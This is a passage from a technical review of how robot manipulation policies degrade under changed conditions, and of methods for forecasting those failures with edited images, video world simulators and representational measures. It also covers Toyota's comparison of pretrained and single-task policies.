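Zhang and colleagues also tested another policy, X-VLA, with a weaker camera shift. When the view was different from the start, X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 36.0% at a quarter of the full shift and to 1.3% at the full shift. The first quarter of the shift thus caused nearly half of the total loss, so "brittle" is a fair description of X-VLA here. HiMem-WAM lost less than four points under the full shift, so the brittleness depends on the policy as well as the change.

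Sudden collapse is easier to find when changes are combined. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested five policies on pairs of changes. For one pair, each change alone left success between 69.6% and 99.2%, but together they cut it to between 9.2% and 12.9%. If the two had acted independently, success should have stayed above 60%. However, the five policies are quite different, so their nearly identical scores are a little suspicious. The test has eight tasks, so a policy that always completed one and never the others would score 12.5%. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy, in which case the test measures the difficulty of the scene more than the brittleness of the policies.

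So the results do not show that failure is generally sudden or generally gradual. Performance declined gradually in one policy when the robot's base was displaced, fell steeply to zero with blur, and hardly changed in dim light. The same camera shift ruined one policy and barely affected another.

### Looking again after a change

When the scene changes mid-task, a policy needs to use the images that come after the change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether a policy does this by comparing its success with live images and with a frozen camera feed, which kept repeating the last image from before the change.

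When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and 0% with frozen ones, a gain of 5.4 points. In undisturbed runs, the gain from live images was about 51.5 points. The benchmark's score is the first gain minus the second, here −46.1. Across all types of mid-task change, the average score was negative for all five policies tested, from −4.1 for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT.

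A negative score means that live images helped less after a change than in undisturbed runs. It doesn't show that the policies ignored the new images or that the images made things worse. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a policy that nearly always fails after a change can't gain many points from anything. But after changes to the robot's own state, π0.5 gained 7.5 points more from live images than in undisturbed runs.

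Taking in new images more often doesn't solve the problem either. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies' average success under five mid-task changes was 21.6% when they carried out the whole of each planned sequence before taking in a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. Zhang and colleagues found that X-VLA succeeded after a change in 10.8% of runs when it took in a new image every two movements, and in 39.2% when it did so every sixteen. Nobody has fully explained these results or the disputed benefits of committing to several actions.

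*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also compared three simple responses to a disturbance with letting the policy continue. The table gives the average success rate in each case.

| Policy | Continue | Pause | "Retry" | Return arm to earlier pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |
| FastWAM | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| π0.5 | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
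| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The retry lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 points. In this test, a "retry" replays movements from a recording of an undisturbed run. The policy doesn't respond to the current scene, so if the cup has moved, the robot reaches for the place where it was in the recording. The result shows that blind repetition can lower success, but the test didn't measure whether a second attempt based on the current scene would help.

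Pausing brought four of the five policies to within about three points of their undisturbed success rates. That makes sense for temporary disturbances, such as a blocked view or a delayed camera feed, but it is harder to explain for the rest, since a pause does not put a moved object back. The gain is worth retesting before anyone builds a fallback on it. The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 15.7 points, which shows that even a brief stop can make a policy perform worse.

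### Memorised motions and other explanations

The most popular explanation for these failures is that policies replay motions they memorised in training. Zhou and colleagues found nearly identical movements when they removed the target object, replaced it with an unrelated one or swapped the instruction for nonsense. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always involved the soup, policies usually went for the soup, and success dropped almost to zero.

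The blank-instruction result is a clear case of a shortcut, like the network that told stars from moons by their location. If a familiar scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can learn the task from the scene alone, and training does little to make it use the instruction. This also explains why rewording an instruction seemed harmless in the table of *LIBERO-PRO* results, since a policy that ignores the words will behave the same however they change.

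The evidence fits less well with literal memorisation, where the arm plays back a fixed motion without using camera images. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, although blind playback would not have needed the images. In the retry test in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 73.8% of disturbed runs when it continued by itself and in about 50% with replayed movements. This also suggests that π0.5 does more than blind playback, but the comparison is rough because the recording may start from a position that the arm has already left.

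The most direct evidence against replay comes from CALVIN. After a block moved, the arm turned towards its new position within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. The arm passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs. In most failures, the policy had evidently registered the move and then failed at a later step, perhaps the grasp. Pakdamansavoji treats this analysis as exploratory, and it covers different policies and tasks from the 2025 tests. Each CALVIN instruction starts from wherever the previous one left the scene, so training for CALVIN may do more to teach a policy to look for the block. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which describes the same three symptoms as *LIBERO-PRO*, says that they "do not by themselves establish memorization".

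The arm can also keep carrying out movements that it planned before the change, but this can't be the main cause of the losses. In the *LIBERO-MAX* runs, π0.5 typically made two such movements before it received a new image, and Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM made seven. However, four of the ten policies in the CALVIN tests make a new plan at every step, so they have no old movements to finish. These four include the policy with the smallest overall loss, RoboFlamingo at 4.4 points, and the one with the largest, GR-1 at 9.9.

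The most likely reason a policy fails after a camera change is that it has learned to move based on where objects appear in one particular view. If the camera turns, a cup appears in a different part of the image and the arm moves to the wrong place. After a camera shift, X-VLA often failed to get within 18 cm of the object. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time when the main camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without one.

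Retraining supports this account. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra recordings with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image noise. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changed starting poses, which the extra recordings did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Much of the weakness therefore came from missing training data, and training on one kind of change helped rather little with another.

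Obstacles give a similar result. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes further training of π0.5 on ten recordings for each of eight tasks. On tasks outside that training, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a shifted camera. Small errors that lead the arm into unfamiliar positions probably also contribute to many of these failures, but none of the four late-2026 benchmarks measures how much.

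### Whether simulated changes are too artificial

Some of the changes are unrealistically abrupt. In CALVIN, a block can instantly jump 6 or 12 cm, and a simulated camera can change its view between one image and the next. A real block slides, and a real camera usually shakes first when someone knocks it. A policy could in principle use the images captured during that movement, so an instantaneous change may be harder to handle than a natural one.

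To keep the tests fair, the researchers checked that the altered tasks remained possible. Pakdamansavoji reports a human check of 400 cases that found none infeasible and two unclear, and the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* team reviewed all 1,648 of its altered tasks six times. These checks don't show how often each change occurs in a kitchen or a warehouse. *LIBERO-MAX* gives its eight changes equal weight in its average. If an arm's camera is bolted to a wall, the camera results hardly matter and the average is too pessimistic. The average also omits slight differences in where a wheeled base parks each time, which is the most relevant change for an arm mounted on one.

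Tests with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. Adding an obstacle lowered no policy's score by more than 8.3 points in *LIBERO-MAX*, yet π0.5 succeeded in only about a fifth of the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* runs with one. The two benchmarks must place their obstacles differently or use tasks in which obstacles are harder to avoid. An engineer can't expect either benchmark's obstacle result to hold for a particular workbench.

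A simulator can run the same attempt twice with a single difference. Nobody can return a real kitchen to exactly the same state, so a real test needs more attempts to detect the same loss. But the severity results all come from simulators, and Wang and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their patterns carry over to real robots. Podolinsky and colleagues did run trials on real robots, but they tested whether failure alarms could help a policy recover.

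The displaced base would be a good first test because it needs only a tape measure. Eighty attempts at each of three offsets and 80 with no offset, 320 in total, would take 16 hours of robot time at three minutes each. Without matched pairs, the standard error on each loss would be about seven points, which is too large to confirm the 7.5-point loss at the mildest level but small enough to detect a loss of 26 points clearly.

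## Forecasting where a robot policy will fail

Measuring a rough severity curve for one policy and one kind of change would take sixteen hours of robot time. A team that retrains its policy every few weeks can't repeat that each time for lighting, clutter, cameras and table height. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of OpenVLA. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast failures before running the robot in the new conditions.

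A forecaster can predict a policy's average success rate ("This policy will succeed 40% of the time under blue light"), rank two conditions ("Blue light will hurt it more than clutter"), or predict the outcome of a single run ("The next attempt will fail"). A forecaster can rank two conditions correctly while being badly wrong about both averages. The easiest forecast to make is a ranking borrowed from other policies, since policies tend to fail on the same changes, but somebody must have tested those policies first.

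### Editing photographs of the scene

Red teaming means attacking a plan or a system to find its weak points. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to find the weak points of robot policies without using the robot. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 recordings of an arm grasping blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit, always under the same lighting and on the same pink mat. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of attempts under those conditions.

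The RoboART method starts from camera images taken at the beginning of ordinary attempts. An image-editing model changes one thing in each image according to a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table or turning the mat blue. It makes four versions, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all. The researchers produced 100 edited images for each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of mat, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a table at a different height. To change the table's height, they zoomed in on the table in the image.

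RoboART then feeds each edited image to the policy and records the policy's internal features, as the SAFE failure monitor does. It measures the distance from these features to the most similar ones that ordinary images produce. A large distance means that the policy is processing the scene differently from anything in its training, whether or not the change would seem important to a person.

To turn distances into a success rate, the researchers set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, here about 35%. The forecast success rate for a new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold, so if 80 of the 100 blue-light images are above it, the forecast is 20%. No theory guarantees that this will work. The method matches only the failure rate, so the ordinary images above the threshold needn't be the ones from which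 the robot fails.

The researchers then built all twelve conditions in the laboratory and ran each policy at least 20 times in each, for more than 500 trials in total. The forecasts differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between forecast and real difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly identified sensitivity to table height as a serious weakness. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

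With only twenty trials, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds 50% of the time will be off by about nine points on average. A forecast error of 10 points is therefore about the smallest this experiment could have shown. Majumdar and colleagues also describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise, which seems generous. The forecasts also depend on how many ordinary images the method uses and how many neighbours it compares, and the headline results come from settings at or near the best of those tried. Most other settings did somewhat worse, and in one case the rank correlation dropped to 0.17. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose.

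The team used the forecasts to improve the policy. It collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts (blue light, the changed table height and the blue mat). After further training, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. A sevenfold rise is possible only from a success rate below about 14%. Success also rose two- to fivefold under other light and mat colours, for which the team had collected no new data. The team did not train a comparison policy on three extra hours of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the forecasts and how much from having more varied data.

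RoboART can't forecast the effect of anything that the first image doesn't show. A heavy can looks the same as a light one, and a cup that moves halfway through the task starts in its usual place. The edited images also have flaws. Coloured light doesn't change the shadows, and two cameras may show a new object inconsistently. But these flaws were probably not the main source of error. When the researchers repeated the forecast with real first images from the altered scenes, the errors were 20 and 21 points, though with only a fifth as many images.

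### Running the policy inside generated video

A video world simulator simulates the whole attempt instead of predicting the outcome from the first image. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind built by further training Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and the robot's next poses, it generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the generator continues from there. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

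The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Under familiar conditions, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real rates but were too low.

To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to change the overhead view and another version of Veo to fill in the other camera views. The changes were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation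 of 0.86, although the simulated rates were again too low.

Choromanski and colleagues also report a "mean maximum rank violation" of 0.06. For each condition, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition the simulator misordered relative to it, then averages these differences across conditions. A perfect ranking scores 0, and 0.06 means that the conditions the simulator misordered had fairly similar real success rates. But four kinds of change are a very small sample, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a positive correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. Comparisons between five versions of the policy add some support, since the simulated and real rates agreed well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there was little difference to forecast.

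The videos also gave hints about why the policy failed. When the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana. In another simulated scene, it was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In a third, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team reproduced these unsafe behaviours with real props, so the simulator is useful for finding hazards that would be dangerous to test for directly. However, the team gives only examples and does not report the number of false alarms.

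The simulator is least reliable when the gripper touches objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. A policy's success often depends on the moment of contact, so an error there can change the outcome even if the rest of the video is flawless. Ma and colleagues concluded from 324,000 simulated segments that, for evaluating policies, a simulator's faithfulness to the robot's actions over a long run matters more than its visual realism over a short one.

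### Six hundred matched runs

The most thorough comparison with real robots since then is in *WALL-SS* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the company X Square Robot. The team ran five versions of a policy on six tasks, from 20 starting arrangements each, once on a real robot and once in a video simulator. The simulated runs used real images only at the start. The people who judged success didn't know which runs were real.

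Across the 30 combinations of task and version, the simulated success rate differed from the real one by 6.2 points on average and was 2.8 points too high overall. Among pairs of versions with different real success rates on a task, the simulator put 89% in the right order. It identified the best version on four of the six tasks, and always using the version it ranked highest would have given a real success rate an average of 2.5 points below that of the best version.

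The simulator was again weakest on contact. It predicted grasping success almost exactly but overestimated success by eight points at the contact stage and by 12 points on insertions, such as sliding a ring onto a rod. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) likewise found the most visible gaps between its simulator and real robots on contact-sensitive tasks such as pulling out a plug.

Simulators may be too optimistic because their training data contains few failures, such as dropped cups. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings of robots consist mostly of successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline simulator turned failed grasps into completed tasks. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two simulators overrated weak policies in particular, making them look closer to the strong ones than they were.

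But simulators can also underrate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a reference simulator that underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. The existing simulator Ctrl-World was too optimistic in *GroundedDream* and too pessimistic in *GE-Sim 2.0*. An engineer therefore can't correct a simulator by subtracting a fixed number, and has to measure its bias with real trials on the robot and tasks in question. *PrimeSim*'s own simulator ranked all eight policies in the correct order, with an average error of 2.8 points, but the comparison was with the LIBERO physics program, which itself differs from a real kitchen.

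### When the simulator is in unfamiliar territory too

*WALL-SS* used tasks held out from training but didn't deliberately change the conditions. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another, and then changed the task by swapping the destinations. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.984 on the familiar task and 0.870 on the swapped one. The mean maximum rank violation rose from 0.022 to 0.171.

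Even the correlation of 0.870 overstates how well the simulator did. The swapped test covered only three policies, with three success rates for each: following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it. Every policy did best at following the instruction and worst at placing the object. Based on the paper's real success rates, a forecast that used only the average for each step, without distinguishing between policies, would have a correlation of 0.74 on the swapped task and 0.79 on the familiar one.

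The simulator did much better on the swapped task when it replayed the real robot's recorded movements, with a correlation of 0.962. This suggests that the problem arises when the policy reacts to slightly wrong images and the simulator continues from those reactions. Results from replayed movements also overstate how well a simulator can forecast, because those movements are available only after the real robot has done the task.

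Tseng and colleagues added a check to the simulator itself. It infers the movements that would have produced the generated video and ends the run if they no longer match the policy's commands. Without this check, the correlation across all seven policies fell from 0.929 to 0.871, with the largest drops on the swapped task.

World models can be brittle in the same way as the policies they test. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) used several of them to plan a robot's actions and found that even mild visual changes sharply reduced success for most. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that an updated policy may reach situations in which the team hasn't validated its simulator. The team then needs new real-world trials, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

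### Familiar accuracy as a guide

Another forecast takes much less work because it uses a test that everybody runs anyway. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on familiar and shifted data, including everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera pictures. Models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, and the relationship was strong across different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Suppose two existing models score 70% and 80% on familiar photographs, and 50% and 62% on shifted ones. A new model that scores 75% on familiar photographs should then score about 56% on shifted ones.

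This forecasts how a new model will cope with a shift only if people have already tested other models on that shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of models agree to estimate their accuracy under the shift, so nobody has to label the new photographs, though somebody still has to collect them.

The relationship is also useful only across a wide range of models. It gives little guidance when scores on familiar tests are nearly equal, as they were for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network and for OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO's original goal tasks.

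Miller and colleagues already reported weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for a collection of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can reverse when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse after the shift. A new model's improvement on the usual test gives an engineer some reason to expect improvement elsewhere, but less if the labels are noisy, which is common in practice.

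### Warning signs inside the network

If the familiar score can mislead, the network's features on the same familiar data may still hold a clue. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, presented measurements of this kind. If each photograph's features mark a point in space, all the photographs of dogs form a cloud. The cloud's effective dimension is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which it spreads. In small experiments, networks with flatter clouds tended to do worse on categories that were absent from their training. (One sentence of the presentation gives the opposite direction, but its plots and table agree on this one.)

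A plausible reason is that a network can compress too much. Details that don't help to tell a dog from a car may be needed to tell two kinds of flower apart, and a network that has discarded those details can't recover them.

The researchers then tested the idea on 20 published network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always scored higher on ImageNet, so a user choosing by ImageNet accuracy would always pick them. On nine other image collections, that choice was right only 37.22% of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing by geometry was right 73.02% of the time. For one network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on flowers from 88.3% to 79.2%, and the effective dimension fell from 11.35 to 9.19. The geometric method's accuracy varied widely between designs, and for one design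 it was right on only one of the nine collections.

Chou and colleagues trained a new final layer for each collection, so they measured how useful a network's features were for new categories, not whether an unchanged network would fail in glare or fog. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) takes related measurements from robot policies, comparing 40 ordinary views with 1,200 altered views of the same scenes. This is closer to the problem of a robot in a strange kitchen, but the method requires altered images, as RoboART does, so it can't predict failure from familiar data alone.

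### Drift toward a constant

Forecasts can also cover what a network will do when it fails. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that networks' outputs often drifted toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a network trained to predict a number with the smallest squared error, for example, that guess is the average answer in the training data.

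A designer can use this by making a cautious action the best blind guess. Suppose a robot sorts five equally common types of part. Choosing the right bin scores 1 point, choosing a wrong bin scores −4, and setting the part aside for a person scores 0. The network predicts the score for each choice. For a part the robot can't see, any one bin has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3, so setting the part aside is best. If an unfamiliar part makes the predictions drift toward these values, the robot will leave it for a person.

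Ordinary imitation learning provides no such protection. If a car's training data consist mostly of driving straight ahead at normal speed, its best prediction without useful sensor input is to keep doing that.

The drift toward a cautious constant is not guaranteed. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a simple kind of network approaches a straight-line function far from its training data, so its output can keep growing instead of settling. The drift also happens only if the input is unfamiliar to the network. When the policies in Fei and colleagues' test reached for the soup instead of the tomato sauce, the scene closely resembled their training, so little pushed them toward caution. A designer who relies on a cautious constant still has to test it on the inputs most likely to cause harm.

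### Why single failures are harder to forecast

Rankings have the best support of the three kinds of forecast. Researchers have used edited photographs and generated video to rank changes to a scene roughly correctly for real robots, and several simulators to rank policies well under familiar conditions. Forecasts of average success are usable where a team has checked them against real trials on the same robot and similar tasks, and much less usable elsewhere. Single failures are harder to forecast because errors that cancel out in an average don't cancel out in a single run.

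The 600 matched runs in *WALL-SS* make this easy to see.

| | Real robot succeeded | Real robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator showed success | 240 | 45 |
| Simulator showed failure | 28 | 287 |

The simulator predicted the wrong outcome in 73 of 600 runs. Of those errors, 45 raised its predicted success rate and 28 lowered it, so the overall rate was too high by only 17 runs, or 2.8 percentage points. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, since a real robot can succeed once and fail once from the same starting arrangement.

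Predicting 527 of 600 runs correctly is still impressive, and it could be useful. If an operator had allowed only the attempts that the simulator showed succeeding, the real success rate would have risen from 45% to 84%. That might be good enough for a warehouse, but not for a robot working next to somebody's hand, because about one in six approved attempts would still have failed. Speed is also an obstacle, since at the rate *SC3-Eval* reports, simulating a 20-second attempt takes about 30 seconds on one high-end chip.

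Most results for single runs are weaker. The best simulator in *WorldLine* (2026) led to a correct verdict on 74% of runs. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), a simulator given the real robots' recorded movements estimated seven policies' success rates with an average error of only 4.76 percentage points over 105 runs. But the paper's percentages imply that the real robots succeeded nine times and the simulator showed ten successes, only three of which matched real ones. The simulator was therefore right about 92 runs, while forecasting failure every time would have been right about 96.

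The predictions that world action models make as they work might also help forecast whether a single run will fail. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviews 20 random failures in ordinary scenes and 20 in altered ones. In the ordinary scenes, the policy's predicted video correctly showed 19 of the failures, such as a block that the gripper never released. The policy acted despite predicting these failures, so a separate check on the predicted video might have stopped it. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene. Either the predicted video diverged from what happened, or the policy predicted that it would grasp the wrong object and then did so. The review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often the policy predicts a failure and then succeeds. An operator would need to know that before letting such a check stop the arm.

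## Robots pretrained on many tasks compared with robots trained on one

An operator can keep a robot away from failures that can be forecast, but better training might leave fewer failures to avoid. The usual approach is to pretrain a policy on recordings of many ordinary tasks, then train it further on the intended one. Exploratory or developmental training therefore has to outperform this approach, not only training on a single task.

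Pretraining can change a severity curve in several ways that look alike in a small test. The columns in this invented example give success rates for increasingly large changes in conditions.

| Size of change | Trained on one task | Pretrained, curve raised | Pretrained, curve flatter | Pretrained, same drop but later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
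| 2 | 40% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 65% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Testing only sizes 0 and 2 would not distinguish the last two columns, since both show a loss of 10 points. At size 4, one policy still succeeds more than half the time, while the other rarely succeeds. Delaying the drop to a larger size is useful, but it doesn't make the policy less brittle.

### Toyota's blind trials

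*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a system in the same situations, a comparison missing from the Waymo recalls. A team at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a policy on about 1,695 hours of recordings. About 1,150 hours came from public robot datasets. The institute supplied the other 545 hours, which covered 532 tasks, mostly by having people steer two-armed robots remotely. The team then made specialists by training copies of the pretrained policy further on one task each.

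The baseline had the same design, but its only robot data came from demonstrations of its one task. Both policies included a vision network already trained on images and captions, so the comparison measures the value of adding broad robot data to broad image data.

On the real robots, the evaluators did not know which policy was running. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy once, in random order, and reset the objects between runs by matching the live camera view to a reference picture. Each policy had 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots and about 200 in simulation, for totals of 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The team counted two policies as different only if a statistical test distinguished them with 95% confidence, after correcting for the number of policies compared on that task. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real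 attempts and disagreed with the original judgment of success or failure in 2.3% of those they rechecked.

This is unusually careful testing for robotics, but only just enough. Barreiros and colleagues point out on the project's website that with 50 attempts, the confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

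### Familiar and changed conditions

In simulation, the changed conditions combined new lighting, backgrounds and surface textures with slightly different cameras. On real robots, the team either moved the task to another robot station or brought in unfamiliar objects and clutter. The table shows the number of tasks on which the pretrained specialist had a significantly higher success rate than the baseline.

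| Tasks | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, included in pretraining | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Real, included in pretraining | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulated, short, absent from pretraining | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated, long, absent from pretraining | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real, long, absent from pretraining | 2 of 5 | not reported |

(The five real-world tests under changed conditions cover three tasks and two kinds of change.) On most of the remaining tasks, the difference between the policies was not statistically significant. When results were averaged over each group of tasks, the pretrained specialists did significantly better in both familiar and changed conditions.

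The increase from 3 to 10 simulated tasks with a significant advantage is the main evidence that pretraining helps more when conditions change, but a count of significant results is a poor measure of how much the advantage grew. Suppose the pretrained specialist is always 10 percentage points ahead, with 200 attempts for each policy. If the success rates are 45% and 55%, the gap is 2.0 standard errors. If a change in conditions lowers them to 10% and 20%, the same gap is 2.8 standard errors. The team compared three policies on these 16 tasks, so a gap must be roughly 2.4 standard errors to be significant. A constant advantage could therefore become significant on more tasks just because both policies got worse.

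The averages are better evidence. In simulation, pretraining raised the average success rate under both the original and the changed conditions. Barreiros and colleagues report that the gap between the pretrained specialists and the baseline widened when conditions changed, so the specialists lost fewer percentage points. On real robots, pretraining also raised success, but there was no clear sign of a smaller drop, though 50 attempts per task could easily miss one.

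The long tasks seem to show the opposite pattern. The pretrained specialists did significantly better on three tasks in familiar conditions but on only one in changed conditions, probably because both policies rarely succeeded once conditions changed, which left little room for a difference. The team also scored how many steps of each task a policy completed, and by that measure the pretrained specialists were significantly better on four of the five simulated tasks in both conditions.

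Partial progress is closer to what engineers mean by graceful degradation. On real robots in familiar conditions, the baseline sometimes made no progress on fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel or on coring and slicing an apple, while the pretrained specialist always completed at least part of the task. The value of partial completion depends on the task, since a partly sliced apple may be useful but a half-fitted brake rotor isn't.

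### What counted as a change

Barreiros and colleagues chose their real-world changes after informal trials and avoided those that made a policy fail from a large number of starting arrangements. This is sensible for comparing policies, since a test that every policy fails does little to distinguish them, but it leaves out the most severe changes. Each test also used only one level of change, so the results cannot show whether pretraining makes performance fall more gradually as the change grows or makes the fall start later.

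Some test conditions that were new to the baseline were not new to the pretrained policy. When the team moved a task to another robot station, the demonstrations for that task included none from the new station, but every real station in the study had contributed recordings to the pretraining data. The pretrained policy had presumably encountered the new station's cameras and table in other tasks. This is a good reason to pretrain for someone who wants a working robot, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the policy can handle conditions that are new to it.

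The size of the benefit is uncertain for two other reasons. First, a coding error wrongly scaled some of the pretraining recordings, and a corrected version of the pretrained policy did better in changed conditions, so the published gap may be too small. Second, the confidence intervals do not account for random variation between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks differed far more on pixelated photographs than on clean ones, so retraining the same robot policies might shift the results most in changed conditions.

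### A fault inherited from pretraining

Pretraining greatly reduced the success rate on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down in familiar conditions. The baseline succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and the pretrained specialist in 33.5%. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the specialist's arm stayed in its starting position until time ran out.

The cause seems to have been idle time at the start of some demonstrations, when the arm stood still because the operator was slow or because recording started before the control screen had loaded. For the simulated tasks, the team cut these idle openings from the demonstrations used to train the specialists and the baseline, but left them in the pretraining data. When the team also cut them from the pretraining data, the resulting specialists started moving promptly. An engineer who checked only the cleaned recordings for the cup task would have found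 nothing wrong.

Cutting the idle frames made the pretrained policy carry out the wrong task more often when it was used without further training. The team suspects that the idle frames had trained it to attend to the instruction, because they come at the start, when the scene gives the fewest clues about what to do.

The freezing also makes the claim about slope less certain, because it disappeared from the cup task when conditions changed. A 35-point deficit on one task lowers the average over 16 tasks by about 2.2 points, so part of the widening gap may come from the end of the freezing rather than from resistance to new lighting. The data files for *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026) record the outcome of each attempt, so anyone can recompute the gap without the affected tasks.

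Simulation would also have been a poor guide to one real result. The pretrained specialist put a kiwi in the centre of the table in 9% of simulated attempts, and the baseline did so in 13.5%. On real robots, which did not freeze, the figures were 82% and 44%. Operators also gave the real robots more time, but that does not explain the reversal, because the gap is wider when the simulator's time limit is applied to the real attempts (70% and 20%).

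### Less data for each new task

The clearest benefit of pretraining may be that a robot needs fewer demonstrations to learn a task. On the five long simulated tasks, a pretrained specialist matched the single-task baseline with less than 30% of the task's demonstrations. When a real robot set a breakfast table, the pretrained specialist beat the baseline with 15% of the demonstrations, about 34 compared with 229. The baseline never completed the whole task in 50 attempts.

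Needing fewer demonstrations for the basic task can also improve robustness, because a team can spend the rest of its budget on unusual conditions. However, pretraining has its own cost, which the savings cover only when the model is used for many tasks.

More pretraining data also helped. The team pretrained further versions on a quarter of the institute's own tasks, on half of them, and on all of them without the public datasets. When each version was then trained on 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, every increase in pretraining data brought a significant improvement. Barreiros and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in performance as the data increased. But they ran all these tests in familiar conditions, so a policy that improved smoothly with more data could still fail abruptly when conditions change, for example if somebody moves the camera.

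### Cleaning homes the robot has never seen

Toyota's robots worked only at laboratory tables. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled two-armed robot in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and it did all three jobs fairly consistently over ten attempts at each. Its model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the same π0.5 that lost most of its success on LIBERO when researchers moved the objects.

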